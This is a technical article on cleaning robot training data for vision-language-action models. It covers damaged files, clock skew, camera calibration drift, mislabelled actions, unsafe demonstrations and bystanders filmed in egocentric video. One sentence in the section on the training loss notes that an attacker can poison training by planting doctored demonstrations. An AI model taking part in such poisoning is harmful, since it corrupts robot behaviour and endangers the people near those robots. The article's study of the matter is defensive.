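# Cleaning robot training data before pre-training: sensor and action faults, unsafe demonstrations and personal data

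## What robot training corpora contain and how they go wrong

An embodied foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains on recordings of many tasks, often from many different robot bodies, and then adapts to control one particular robot. The most common type is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the red block" and outputs robot movements. Engineers call the trained model a policy when they treat it as a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. The model learns this rule from the recordings, which show people at work or robots under remote control. The recordings also contain camera drift, wrong movement labels, dangerous habits and the faces of strangers. Curation means finding such material and deciding what to do about it, ideally before training starts.

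### Pre-training and post-training

Pre-training runs over the whole corpus and gives the model its general skill. Post-training is any training after that, usually on a small, selected set of demonstrations for the robot and the job at hand. (A demonstration, or episode, is one continuous recording of one task.)

Pre-training data is far larger than the set of demonstrations used to adapt a robot to a particular task. NVIDIA trained GR00T 2, a robot model announced in November 2026, on about 403,000 hours of egocentric video, recorded by a camera worn by the person doing the task, plus 10,000 hours from hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation, in which a person drives a robot remotely. Those figures come from *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), a report for the Chinese business site Huxiu. NVIDIA then tested the model on 50 tasks that the target robot had never performed. Its average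 success rate was 40% with no further data, 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five, according to *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), NVIDIA's own announcement. Five demonstrations come to less than three minutes of recording, so an engineer can watch them all and throw out a bad take, whereas watching the pre-training data would take one person about fifty years of continuous viewing.

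In September 2026 the humanoid maker Figure ran a fairly clean comparison that shows how much the large, unwatched part of the training data contributes to the final behaviour. Its Helix 2.5 model completed 237 of 420 trials (56%) in thirty homes that the robot had never entered, as 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports. A policy with the same hardware and task data, but without pre-training on Figure's video corpus, completed 9%. Figure's publicity uses the word "zero-shot", but only the homes and the objects were new. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* points out that Figure had already trained the three behaviours in the test (tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels) on data from other places. Both policies had that task data, so the gap between them is due to the pre-training.

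Most VLAs start from a model that already handles web images and text. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order, in which developers first train the image encoder and the language model on image-text pairs, web text and video captions, then fine-tune the result on robot demonstrations. They do this mostly because there is much less robot data than web data. Open X-Embodiment, a standard pooled collection of robot data, holds roughly one million demonstrations from 22 robot bodies. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) notes that the biggest language models train on tens of trillions of tokens (word fragments). A model trained on web data can already, to some extent, identify a mug and interpret "beside the kettle", and robot data is far too expensive to use for teaching that. Helix 2.5 is an exception, because Figure started it from random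 weights and pre-trained it on human video alone. Its predecessor, Helix 02, began as a vision-language model. Web training also introduces the web's biases and harmful content, which cleaning the robot recordings does not remove.

### What each kind of recording captures

Teleoperation gives the most direct data. The robot logs its own joint positions and commands while the operator drives it, so the action label (the movement the model must learn to output for a frame) is a logged command rather than an estimate. But Hughes, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCap-10k*, call teleoperation slow, expensive and hard to extend to unusual places and tasks. 易 (2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, found teleoperated data selling in China for about 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, compared with 100 to 300 yuan for data that people collect without a robot.

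Data from hand-held grippers falls in between. A person carries an instrumented version of a robot's gripper through an ordinary kitchen or shop, and the device records where it went and when it closed. Because no robot is present, the data doesn't show how an arm's joints would have made the same movement. People also handle things differently with a gripper than with their bare hands.

In egocentric video, the person wears a camera but nothing on their hands. Paxton (2026), in *Ep#102*, the notes to a robotics podcast, says in its favour that it is cheap to collect, covers the breadth of real human tasks and shows real physics. The video has no record of the action, so software has to estimate the position of the hands in each frame, and the developer then has to translate those hand movements into movements that a robot can make. O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion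 data*, lists information that is still missing even with good tracking, including joint torques, touch and the limits of any particular robot's motors. 易 gives the example of a seamstress who feels through her fingertips whether the cloth lies straight and adjusts her grip, while the camera on her head records only the adjustment and not what she felt.

Internet video is the least controlled material, since nobody filmed it to train robots. Hughes and colleagues mention one collection that pools a million hours of video of people, with body positions estimated from single-camera footage. A single camera cannot measure distance directly, so the software infers it from the apparent size of the hand. But a small hand close to the lens and a large hand further away can look the same in the footage.

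### How much there is

By late 2026 several makers had announced corpora of around 100,000 hours, but an announced total can include footage that has not been released. Paxton wrote in September that the company Lightwheel had released 100,000 hours in EgoSuite-Open100K, but Hughes and colleagues found 10,000 hours public in November. Lightwheel's own pages support the lower count. *EgoStandard* lists 90,000 hours of head-camera video as a "planned duration", and *EgoPro* covers the remaining 10,000 hours, which add wrist cameras. The dataset card for *Egocentric-100K*, a corpus of manual labour, gives its total to the hour.

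| Corpus | Size | Content | Labels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-1M (NVIDIA) | 100,000 hours public, from an internal 1 million | Human demonstrations | Head and hand tracking, language | O’Shei |
| EgoSuite-Open100K (Lightwheel) | 100,000 hours planned, 10,000 public in November 2026 | Homes, shops, industry | Hand pose, some full-body pose | Hughes and colleagues, Lightwheel |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 hours | 14,228 workers | No 3D labels | *Egocentric-100K*, Hughes and colleagues |
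| RoboCap-10k | 10,000 hours, 1,378,462 episodes | Paid work in 11 countries | Head and hand pose, captions | Hughes and colleagues |
| Index (Figure) | 37.5 million clips by October 2026 | Chores and jobs in 112 countries | Figure's own annotation | 易 |

Unlike the others, Index, the corpus behind Helix 2.5, keeps growing. 智东西's *Figure正式发布Index* (2026) reports that Figure tried buying data but found that suppliers could not meet its needs for volume, variety and quality. Figure instead built a phone app and pays people to film themselves doing housework or their jobs. 张 (2026), in *机器人开始向更多人类买数据*, reports that about 30 minutes of new video arrive every second. That is 43,200 hours a day, more than four times the whole of RoboCap-10k, and watching all of it once would take 1,800 people working around the clock. Figure screens the video, checks it for cheating, removes duplicates, rebalances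 the data and annotates it, and at this rate software has to do nearly all of the judging.

Hours are also a crude measure of what a model can learn. A roboticist told 易 in an interview that repeating one clip to fill 100,000 hours adds hardly any information. Figure's counts of tasks and environments are more informative, averaging 373 different tasks and 116 environments per thousand hours of Index.

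### What the training loss measures

Developers train most VLAs by behaviour cloning: the model sees a recorded observation, predicts an action, and gets a penalty that depends on how far the prediction lies from the action in the recording. Averaged over all frames, the penalty is

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} d\big(\pi_\theta(o_{i,t},\,l_i),\;a_{i,t}\big)$$

Here $M$ is the number of demonstrations, $T_i$ is the number of frames in demonstration $i$, and $N$ is the total number of frames. The observation is $o$, the instruction $l$ and the action label $a$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable weights $\theta$, and $d$ is a distance such as the squared difference. Li and colleagues write the same objective as the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded action. The two versions agree up to constants if the policy's output is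 a bell curve of fixed width around its prediction, because the negative logarithm of a bell curve is a squared distance plus a constant.

The formula contains only observations, instructions, actions and model weights. It has no term for whether an action was a good idea, whether it endangered anyone, or whether the people in the picture had agreed to appear, so a frame of reckless behavior counts as much as a frame of careful behavior.

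Suppose that 100 recordings include the same view of a bench saw with its blade still spinning. In 98 of them the worker waits, and in 2 the worker reaches across. With the probability version of the loss, the best possible policy matches these frequencies, so a robot that samples its actions from that policy reaches across the blade about one time in fifty. With squared distance, the best prediction is the average of the labels. If reaching means moving the hand 30 cm, the robot moves it 0.6 cm towards the blade, which no worker ever did. In real training, no two frames are identical and the network generalises across similar ones, but the optimum still reproduces the bad actions in proportion or blends them into the good ones. An attacker can exploit this by planting doctored demonstrations in the training set, and Li and colleagues trace this kind of data poisoning back to the training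 objective.

GR00T 2 is a world-action model, which predicts future camera images along with the robot's actions. This allows it to learn from human video that has no control data. Because images are training targets as well as inputs, whereas a plain VLA uses them only as inputs, the model also learns to predict any frozen camera feeds or strangers' faces in the data.

### Three kinds of fault

Sensor and action artefacts are features of a recording that come from the equipment or the recording process rather than the task. The RoboCap, a hat with six cameras, is a well-measured example. Heat and rough handling in the field turn its paired cameras relative to each other, typically by about half a degree. This shifts estimated depth by 1 to 2 cm at the distance where hands work, while a simple two-fingered gripper has a margin of error of only about a centimetre when it grasps something.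 Random label errors tend to average out over many frames, but more data does not correct a consistent error, such as every label in a session being 1.5 cm too deep. All sources contain artefacts, including many in teleoperation logs, but wrong action labels come mostly from human video, where every label is an estimate. Hughes and colleagues say that their hand-tracking errors concentrate on fingers hidden from view during a tight grasp, when accurate finger positions are important.

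An unsafe demonstration shows dangerous behaviour, such as a cook steadying an onion with her fingertips just ahead of the knife, even if the recording has no technical faults. Most of this material probably comes from egocentric video of people doing real work, because that is where the blades and machines are. In RoboCap-10k, food cutting and processing, metalworking and woodworking together make up 17.5% of the hours, or about 1,750 hours. Most of that footage may well show competent people working safely, but nobody has published a count of the rest. A motion can also be safe for a person but unsafe for a robot that copies it. For example, a cook can feel the flat of the blade against her knuckles, but a robot trained on the video has no such signal.

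Head-mounted cameras record personal data because they film whatever the wearer faces. Hughes and colleagues found customers, co-workers and passers-by in their workplace footage, and sometimes the wearer in a mirror. Internet video has the same problem, and video from homes also shows their interiors. Teleoperation usually takes place at a site the developer controls, so it records fewer strangers, but a robot in someone's house still films the household. The RoboCap wearers signed consent forms, but these don't cover the customers they filmed.

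A single clip can have all of these faults. For example, a miscalibrated camera might record a butcher working too fast in front of a queue of shoppers.

### Four possible decisions

Curation, then, comes down to choosing what happens to each segment, where a segment may be a whole demonstration or a few seconds of one. The choices are easiest to see if each frame in the loss gets a weight $w_{i,t}$:

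$$L_w(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sum_{i,t} w_{i,t}}\sum_{i,t} w_{i,t}\; d\big(\pi_\theta(o_{i,t},\,l_i),\;a_{i,t}\big)$$

- **Keep** the segment as it is, with a weight of 1.
- **Correct** it, which changes the observation or the action label. Re-estimating the angles of a drifted camera and recomputing the hand positions is a correction, and so is blurring a face.
- **Label or reweight** it. A label such as "failed attempt" goes in with the instruction, so that the model can learn to tell this behaviour from the behaviour that the developer wants. A lower weight just makes the segment count for less.
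- **Remove** it, which for training purposes means a weight of 0.

Some datasets contain only the positions that a headset computed while the person was moving, so errors in those positions can't be corrected later. RoboCap-10k includes the video from all six cameras, so anyone with a better hand tracker can redo the labels.

Removing data is common, but it changes the makeup of what is left. When 易 tested one Chinese data-collection platform by wiping tables for half an hour, the platform accepted a little over 20 minutes of the footage. RoboCap-10k keeps only two-handed work that passes its tracking checks, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that one-handed work, fast movement and poor lighting are underrepresented as a result. Robots will encounter all three. For personal data, setting a recording's weight to 0 is not enough by itself, because the file, which may show a stranger's face,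 is still stored.

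## Finding faults in cameras, clocks and calibration

The checks that take the least work come first, because a video has to open before anyone can test its timing. Later checks take more work and look for faults that are harder to see. For example, a recording can pass every visual inspection and still have labels that are several centimetres off.

### Damaged files and missing streams

A demonstration usually consists of several streams, such as two to six videos, joint positions and gripper commands. A video file's header can overstate its length, so the reliable test is to decode every frame and compare the count with the number of rows in the robot's log. *Phoenix* (2026) describes a robot model and the pipeline behind its 39,306 hours of training data. The pipeline includes this test after every format conversion. Human Archive uses a lighter version for *HA-Ego-1K*, a small public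 set of head-camera video. The team reads each file's codec, duration and frame count with a standard tool and compares them across the six cameras.

Sometimes a whole stream is missing. *ACME* (2026), a dataset of robots moving among pedestrians, lists 2.2 hours without images because an image sensor lost its connection. *ZERITH V2.5* (Han, Ruby and colleagues, 2026) found corrupted files and arm poses that consisted of zeros in the robot dataset that *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) introduced. The zeros are the worse fault because they load without an error. A zero position normally puts the hand at the origin of the robot's coordinates, often inside the robot's own base, and training on squared distance pulls the policy's predictions towards that point. Real sensors almost never report exact zeros on every axis for several frames in a row, so any such run is worth flagging.

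Gaps are much more common. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a corpus of phone video of skilled work, counts any interval between frames longer than 1.5 times the nominal one as a gap, and 5.5% of its episodes contain at least one. *FOMI* (2026), which presents a hand-held gripper with force feedback, excludes any episode in which its camera, running at 100 frames a second, leaves a gap of more than 20 ms, or two nominal intervals. One lost frame leaves a gap of about two intervals, so a limit of 1.5 catches it even with some timing jitter, but a limit of exactly two can miss it.

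Han and colleagues published failure rates for 130,688 records from ABC-130K, a public robot dataset of about 3,550 hours:

| Check | Passed | Repairable | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in non-image streams | 21.91% | 73.01% | 5.08% |
| Overlapping timestamps | 66.55% | 30.63% | 2.81% |
| Lost camera frames | 97.40% | – | 2.60% |

Most of the logs had faults, but few of the videos did. If the training code ignores the timestamps and joins the log rows on either side of a gap, the arm appears to jump. For an arm moving at 0.5 m/s, half a second of missing data becomes a 25 cm movement in a single step, and a policy that imitates such steps will occasionally lurch.

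### Black, frozen and blurred frames

*CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) pooled eight public robot datasets and looked for corrupted frames using intensity statistics, such as the average and standard deviation of pixel brightness. A black frame has an average near zero, and a flat grey one has a standard deviation near zero. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, an average below 10 or a standard deviation below 5 is a reasonable starting threshold, but somebody should check a hundred flagged frames before deleting any, because valid frames can also be dark, such as those filmed in a kitchen at night.

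A frozen camera is harder to detect from the images alone, because a waiting robot also produces a still picture. The joint log shows whether the robot was moving. If five or more consecutive frames are identical while the gripper moves more than a centimetre, the camera has frozen. A single duplicate frame is weak evidence, because re-encoding a video can create one. The inspectors for *RoboMIND 2.0* check each video by eye for frozen views, flicker and colour shifts, and note the time of each fault.

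*Phoenix* describes a complete method for detecting blur. The software samples eight frames from a clip, converts them to greyscale and shrinks the shorter side to 256 pixels. It then applies a Laplacian filter, which responds to fine detail, and divides the energy of the response by the energy of the image's brightness gradients, so that a low-contrast scene does not count as blurred. The software flags a clip for human review if the median score is below 0.18 and fewer than half of the frames reach that value, which means at least five of the eight must score below it.

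When an image is frozen or black, the same picture appears with many different actions, so it doesn't help predict them and the policy learns to rely on joint positions instead. The robot should then make a smooth, typical movement that doesn't adjust when someone shifts the object by 5 cm. This is a prediction based on how training works, not a measured result.

### Swapped camera names

Liang and colleagues also had to correct camera names in the public data, where one view carried the label of another. This mistake is easy to make when software names cameras by the port they are plugged into. Human Archive warns users that the device number in its file names is only a port number, and tells them to identify cameras by the position label.

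An engineer can detect swapped wrist camera names by correlating the image motion in each wrist video with the speed of each arm, since the view from a wrist camera changes when its arm moves. If the "left" video follows the right arm more closely, the names are swapped. The test is inconclusive for episodes in which both arms move together, but the cables rarely change during a session, so a majority vote across the session's episodes can settle it. Renaming the files fixes the fault without losing any data.

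A policy trained on a mixture of correct and swapped camera names cannot determine which arm a wrist view comes from. It would probably use the head camera to reach the general area, then make its last corrections with the wrong hand or towards the wrong side.

### Clock skew

Training code pairs each image with the action nearest to it in time. If one stream's clock runs late, every pair is wrong. At 15 frames a second, a frame lasts 67 ms, and a hand moving at 0.5 m/s covers 3.3 cm in that time. A one-frame offset therefore puts the label 3.3 cm from where the hand was in the image. The error is just speed times skew:

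$$e = v\,\Delta t$$

Dividing the margin for position error by the speed gives the largest timing offset allowed between streams. For a simple gripper with a centimetre of margin, the streams must agree to within 20 ms at 0.5 m/s, or 100 ms at 0.1 m/s.

Some public data is much less closely synchronized than this. Han and colleagues found a delay of about one second in AgiBot World Beta, a collection of real-robot demonstrations. It supplies 2,376 of the 9,844 hours of robot data used to train CogACT2. They also found images out of step with actions in RoboChallenge, a smaller public dataset.

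Detecting a skew requires a signal that appears in both streams. *RoboCap* (Ali, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), the companion report on the six-camera hat, compares the rotation rate from the hat's gyroscope with the rotation calculated from the images. After calibration, the remaining offset is at most 3 ms. The same comparison works on a robot, using joint speed and the arm's movement in the images. *ACME* used QR codes with embedded timestamps to align an overhead camera with the robot's data after recording.

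Two videos with the same number of frames can still be misaligned by a constant offset. Human Archive drops any clip whose six videos differ in length by more than one frame, about 33 ms, but their alignment also depends on the start times in the recorder's log. Calculating a frame's time from its number can also introduce errors. In *HubEgo-100K*, the video drifts from its nominal frame rate by a median of 17 ms over an episode, but by 155 ms at the 95th percentile, in which time an object moving at 0.5 m/s travels almost 8 cm.

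Recording more than one time for each sample helps engineers distinguish delivery delays from sensor faults. The robot system in *Pixel* (2026) stores both the timestamp in each sensor message and the time the computer received it. The difference between them is the delivery delay.

In *Facet-0*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) reject any episode in which the skew between channels exceeds their tolerance, rather than interpolating. Their robots fit memory modules and processors into computers with clearances of 0.1 to 0.3 mm, and their model learns to predict contact force along with movement. First contact appears in the force signal as a sudden step, which interpolation would turn into a gradual ramp. Interpolation is also generally unsuitable for a faulty clock, because it assumes the timestamps are correct and so produces a smooth signal at the wrong times.

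Wang, Clark and Song (2026), in *Chronos Policy*, tested how timing errors affect a policy. They disturbed the timing at deployment rather than in the training data, but in both cases the policy acts on a relation between image and action that no longer holds. In simulation, a standard imitation-learning policy picked moving objects off a conveyor belt in 73.1% of trials when the timing matched its training. Success fell to 15.6% when the rate and delay of the observations varied moderately, and to 1.8% when the policy's actions took effect after delays of up to 200 ms. With the same action delays, success was still 51.3% in a task where the robot pivots an object by pushing on it.

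A policy with a timing fault can pass every test in which the objects lie still. When an object moves, however, the robot consistently reaches behind or ahead of it. An engineer can roughly estimate the timing skew by dividing the distance of the miss by the object's speed, then subtracting the robot's known delay.

If a dataset keeps accurate timestamps, a policy can also learn to handle irregular timing. Wang and colleagues gave their policy the capture time of every observation and the intended time of every action, and varied both during training. With delays of up to 200 ms, the policy succeeded on the conveyor in 76.4% of trials. This method doesn't help when the timestamps are wrong.

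### Calibration drift

Stereo cameras measure distance from disparity, the difference between the horizontal positions of the same point in the left and right images. With focal length $f$ in pixels, baseline $b$ (the distance between the cameras) and disparity $d$, the distance is

$$z=\frac{fb}{d}$$

A small disparity error $\Delta d$ changes $z$ by the slope of this curve. Substituting $d=fb/z$ gives

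$$|\Delta z|\approx\frac{fb}{d^2}\,\Delta d=\frac{z^2\,\Delta d}{fb}$$

The RoboCap's front cameras have a focal length of about 600 pixels and sit 86.8 mm apart. At 0.65 m, roughly where the hands work, a one-pixel error produces a depth error of $0.65^2/(600\times0.0868)=0.0081$ m, or 0.8 cm, which Ali and colleagues round to a centimetre. The depth error grows with the square of the distance, so a one-pixel error at 1.3 m produces a depth error of 3.2 cm.

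At this focal length, a half-degree turn, which is typical of deployed hats (the range is 0.2 to 1.1 degrees), shifts the middle of an image by about 5 pixels. Only part of the shift lies along the direction of the disparity, which is probably why the depth bias is 1 to 2 cm rather than 4 cm. Glasses can have the same problem. Ali and colleagues cite a deformation of about 0.4 degrees in Meta's research glasses caused by the wearer just taking them off.

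Depth maps made with the old factory calibration are sharp and complete, but their scale and shape are wrong, so nobody would find the fault by looking at them. If the relative position of two cameras is known, a point in one image must match a point on a particular line in the other, called the epipolar line. The distance in pixels between the matching point and this line indicates the calibration error, and it can be measured from ordinary footage. In a sample of 150 devices, the median distance for the front camera pair was 3.8 pixels with the factory calibration and 0.56 pixels after recalibration.

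For RoboCap-10k, Hughes and colleagues recalibrate every recording session. They match points between all cameras with overlapping views, hold the left-front camera fixed and solve for the rotations of the other five together, so that the rotations are consistent across camera pairs. They leave the distances between cameras at their factory values, because the epipolar test cannot detect a change in overall scale. They reject a session if any camera has no usable solution, or if the remaining error is above 1 pixel on the front cameras or 1.5 pixels on the side ones. The remaining error is 0.62 pixels for the median device and 0.99 for the worst.

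If all of that 0.62 pixels were disparity error, depth would be off by about half a centimetre at 0.65 m. However, epipolar error is measured perpendicular to the epipolar line, whereas disparity runs along it, so a low value is good evidence of a sound calibration but not a direct measurement of depth. Ali and colleagues measured depth directly by filming a printed board with a single hat over seven sessions. Recalibration cut the depth error within 0.8 m from 2.3% to 1.1%, or from 1.5 cm to 0.7 cm at 0.65 m.

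An engineer with a different rig can use the depth formula to set a limit on disparity error, which is the acceptable depth error times $fb/z^2$. On the RoboCap, the limit is 1.2 pixels for a depth error of 1 cm at 0.65 m. Human Archive also uses a six-camera cap, but supplies one calibration per device and copies it into every clip. If those cameras turn as much as the RoboCap's, users should recalibrate before they trust any distances. *HubEgo-100K* comes from 56 phone models and includes no camera calibration.

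A robot's own arm can serve as the calibration target. The pipeline described in *From Foundation to Application* (2026) runs the recorded joint positions through a geometric model of the robot and draws the resulting arm over the video. If the drawn arm doesn't line up with the real one even at rest, the fault is probably in the calibration or the joint sensors. If it lines up at rest but lags behind during movement, a clock fault is more likely.

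Joint sensors do cause such errors. *AIRoA MoMa* (2026), which describes data collection with a fleet of mobile robots, reports that offsets in the joint encoders made policies drift slowly, and that the team removed the offsets with a correction for each robot. A camera with a constant depth bias should instead make the gripper always close too near or always too far. The RoboCap team has not yet measured how much a centimetre of label accuracy affects task success, so the pixel limits are based on the geometry of grasping and not on tests with trained policies.

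### Inconsistent coordinate frames

Two datasets can each be correct and still contradict each other if their coordinate axes differ. If the x axis points forward in one lab and left in another, the same reach away from the robot gets two different labels. A model trained on both has to infer the convention from the look of the scene, and when it infers the wrong one, the arm moves in the wrong direction.

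*Phoenix* gives the conversion for a hand at position $p$ with rotation $R$:

$$\tilde p=Ap,\qquad \tilde R=ARB$$

The matrix $A$ rotates the source's reference axes so that x points forward, y left and z up. $B$ rotates the axes attached to the gripper, which labs also define differently. Leaving out $B$ gives the hand the right position but the wrong orientation, which is easy to miss in a plot of positions.

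Some of these faults can be found by checking the data against basic physical facts. A robot's hand should rise when it picks something up, so the axes are suspect if the hand's recorded height does not increase after the gripper closes in, say, nine out of ten pick-ups. Positions several times further away than the arm can reach usually mean that someone logged millimetres as metres. Gripper readings need a separate check, because some sources record the opening in metres and others on a scale from 0 to 1. Han and colleagues found inconsistent gripper units even within one dataset, AgiBot World Beta.

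Liang and colleagues go further and express every movement relative to the camera, so that the same movement in the picture has the same label on any robot. They first standardise the conventions for the robot's base and for the reference point on the tool. Where hand positions are missing, they calculate them from the joint angles and the geometry of the arm. They also need to know where the camera was, and for 21% of their robot data, about 2,000 hours, the original datasets don't include that. (This is the one share they report. They give no counts for the renamed cameras or the corrupted frames.)

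To recover the camera position, their software tracks points on the arm through the video and finds a position consistent with their paths. It then renders the robot from that position and adjusts the camera, the bases of the arms and a time offset until the rendered outline matches the real one. For many episodes, the outlines don't match. Since cameras rarely move within a short session, the software then tries solutions from other episodes and keeps one only if it makes the outlines match.

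To test whether this work helped, the researchers trained a second model in which that 21% kept its labels in robot coordinates. Success fell from 64.4% to 63.4% on simulated two-armed tasks in randomised scenes, from 55.2% to 53.7% on a test of following instructions, and from 15.0% to 13.0% on RoboDojo, a harder benchmark. The drops are small and any one of them could be noise, but all three are in the same direction. Because the robot-coordinate labels were correct in their own terms, the experiment measures the effect of mixing conventions. Labels with a wrong axis would probably do more damage.

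### When to correct and when to reject

A fault is a good candidate for correction if it has a single cause that stays constant through a session, and if something other than the faulty label can confirm the repair. Camera rotation, a fixed delay, swapped names and axis conventions all qualify. A skew that changes during an episode doesn't qualify, and neither does a long gap, because the recording doesn't contain the missing information.

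Short gaps fall in between. Han and colleagues interpolate gaps of up to 14 frames and reject longer ones, whereas Liang and colleagues treat a gap as a break once it reaches a full second. How much error a straight line introduces depends on how hard the hand accelerates. For acceleration $a$ and a gap of length $T$, the line is off by at most

$$e_{\max}=\frac{aT^2}{8}$$

At 30 frames a second, 14 frames last 0.47 s, and with a moderate acceleration of 2 m/s² the error can reach 5.5 cm. Keeping the error under a centimetre requires a limit of 0.2 s, or 6 frames. A 14-frame limit is safe for an arm that is barely moving but loose for quick movements, so it would be better to base the limit on acceleration than on frame count.

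Han and colleagues kept 2,363 hours of ABC-130K with filtering alone, and interpolation and realignment raised that to 2,864 hours, a gain of 21%. They didn't test whether the repaired hours improved the policy. For three other public datasets, they accepted only records that passed the gap check outright. *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), which also draws on ABC-130K, describes a pipeline that discards whole episodes for timestamp gaps, missing video or video out of step with the robot's state. Applied literally, a rule against any gap would remove 78% of the ABC-130K records.

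Deng and colleagues reject a whole episode for clock skew, which affects all of it, but cut out only the affected segment when calibration drifts beyond their limits or a sensor saturates. Preventing faults is better still. The *AIRoA MoMa* team lost frames when the network was unstable until they started recording on the robot itself, which also fixed the problem for every later dataset.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that RoboCap-10k has a shortage of fast work, poorly lit work and heavily occluded hands. Strict checks like these cause that shortage, mostly for optical reasons. The RoboCap's exposure can last up to 10 ms, during which a hand moving at 1 m/s travels a centimetre, or about 9 pixels at working distance. A dim room makes long exposures more likely. The same clip can then fail the blur test, lose its head tracking and provide too few matching points for recalibration, even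 though the worker did nothing wrong and the cameras were working properly.

A developer can measure this loss of footage by comparing pass rates across tasks, lighting levels and hand speeds. If a check rejects a third of the night-time footage and 5% of the rest, its threshold is partly filtering by brightness, and someone should watch a sample of the rejected footage before applying it. Some of that footage may still be usable if training ignores the faulty labels. *Phoenix* excludes missing or invalid action values from the training loss individually, so the model can still learn from the video and the other arm when the reading for one arm is unreliable.

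## Finding faults in recorded actions

A log can record the wrong movement even when its timestamps and coordinate axes are correct. For each arm, a teleoperation log usually contains a commanded target (where the operator told the arm to go), a measured state (where the arm was, according to its joint sensors) and a gripper signal, which may be a command, a measurement or both. Some robots also log the force and torque at the wrist.

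Either the command or the measured state can serve as the action label, and the choice matters most during contact. Many arms behave like a spring attached to their target. If the operator puts the target 2 cm below a table top and the arm's stiffness is 500 N/m, the hand stops at the surface and presses on it with 10 N. A policy trained on the measured positions would aim for the surface and press with almost no force. When a gripper closes on a 6 cm mug, the command is "fully closed" but the measured opening stops at 6 cm, so a policy that imitates the measurement will touch the mug without squeezing it. Commands are therefore usually the better labels, and the measured state is useful for checking them.

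### Comparing the command with the motion

An arm always lags a little behind its command. An engineer can measure the lag by shifting the arm's speed curve in time until it best matches the command's. A steady lag is a normal property of the controller and does little harm if the policy will run on the same robot, but it causes problems when some datasets are labelled with commands and others with measured states. With a lag of 100 ms and a hand moving at 0.5 m/s, the command is 5 cm ahead of the hand, so the two kinds of label differ by that much. A lag that varies within an episode more likely comes from the network or an overloaded computer.

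When logging software stalls, it repeats the last reading for a while and then jumps to the current one. The repeated readings look like an idle arm, but sensors are noisy, so some readings should change slightly even when the arm is still. *Motion Trimming for Physical AI*, a guide from the data-software company Daft, shows a few rows from DROID, a widely used set of about 76,000 teleoperated demonstrations. The arm is almost motionless in these rows, yet five of its seven joint readings change slightly from one row to the next, while the other two repeat exactly. A run of frames in which all seven repeat exactly is therefore suspicious, especially if the command is changing.

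A motor that has reached its limit shows a different pattern, in which the command keeps moving and the arm falls behind. Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, measure how often the actions in an episode come close to their limits:

$$s=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i\in V}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{t,i}$$

Here $z_{t,i}$ is 1 if action dimension $i$ is within a small margin of its minimum or maximum at time $t$, and 0 otherwise. $T$ is the number of time steps, and $V$ is the set of dimensions that vary enough to test. It makes sense to leave the gripper out of $V$ too, because a working gripper is usually fully open or fully closed.

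An arm that has reached a joint limit also stops following its command, and the video may not show the fault. In one of Narayanan and colleagues' recordings, a humanoid successfully passes an object from one hand to the other, but the log shows both arms stretched almost to their limits. A policy that copies this motion has no room to correct if the object is a few centimetres further away.

Force sensors also saturate, which flattens the top of the signal. Facet-0 learns to predict contact force, so a saturated reading would give it the sensor's limit in place of the true force. This is one reason Deng and colleagues removed segments with saturated readings. They also removed segments with teleoperation faults and segments where something hides the part for a sustained period.

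### Jumps, reversed grippers and mixed units

A hand with a top speed of 1 m/s can move at most 6.7 cm between frames at 15 frames a second, so a larger step is an error in the log. Liang and colleagues set limits on both translation speed and rotation, and exclude either the bad interval or the whole episode. A wrist that turns from 179° to −179° has moved only 2°, although the recorded angle changes by 358°, so software should compare the orientations themselves before it rejects anything. Jumps can also come from misfiled recordings. According to Daft, some DROID episodes in one public version have a second, stray recording under the same episode number. If the two were joined end to end, the arm would appear to leap from one scene to another.

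Deng and colleagues treat a jump differently if a correction follows it. They keep both the anomalous and corrected trajectories and use them as a pair in post-training, because the pair shows a failure and a recovery. That makes sense for an operator's error, but not for a jump that only the logger produced, because the robot had nothing to recover from.

Datasets often use opposite signs for the gripper signal, so 1 can mean open in one and closed in another. If 30% of the data has the wrong sign, a policy trained on squared error will close the gripper only 70% of the way. If the log includes the measured finger width, an engineer can use it to determine the sign. Otherwise, they can check a few dozen pick-ups on video, since an object that travels with the hand must be in a closed gripper. Narayanan and colleagues also count how many times per second the gripper switches between open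 and closed. A simple pick-and-place needs two switches, so ten in 20 seconds suggests that the operator was struggling or the signal was unstable.

The arm's action may be an absolute position, a change in position or a velocity. A zero tells the arm to stay still under the last two conventions and to go to the origin under the first. Even a single dataset can produce models with different conventions. openpi's *Training on DROID*, a guide to the training code that the robotics company Physical Intelligence publishes, notes that the original DROID models output joint velocities, but recommends joint positions for new ones because velocities are much harder to simulate. When the documentation is unclear, the log itself can usually identify the convention. With $a_t$ as the action, $q_t$ as the measured state and $\Delta t$ as the time between frames, the engineer calculates three errors:

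$$E_{\text{abs}}=\sum_t\lVert a_t-q_{t+1}\rVert$$

$$E_{\text{change}}=\sum_t\lVert a_t-(q_{t+1}-q_t)\rVert$$

$$E_{\text{vel}}=\sum_t\lVert a_t\,\Delta t-(q_{t+1}-q_t)\rVert$$

After correcting for lag, the right convention should give the smallest error in episodes where the arm moves. If all three conventions give large errors, the log has some other fault.

A few bad values can damage good data through normalisation, which rescales every action dimension to a common range before training. Suppose real movements are at most 2 cm per step in either direction, and the policy divides the range from the minimum to the maximum into 256 levels. Each level then covers 0.16 mm. One false step of 1 m stretches the range to 1.02 m, so each level covers 4 mm and the real movements span only about ten levels. Using the 1st and 99th percentiles as the ends of the range prevents this, but it also clips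 the fastest real movements. It fails for an arm that moves in fewer than 1% of frames, because both percentiles are close to zero.

### AXIS's checks and the cost of smoothing

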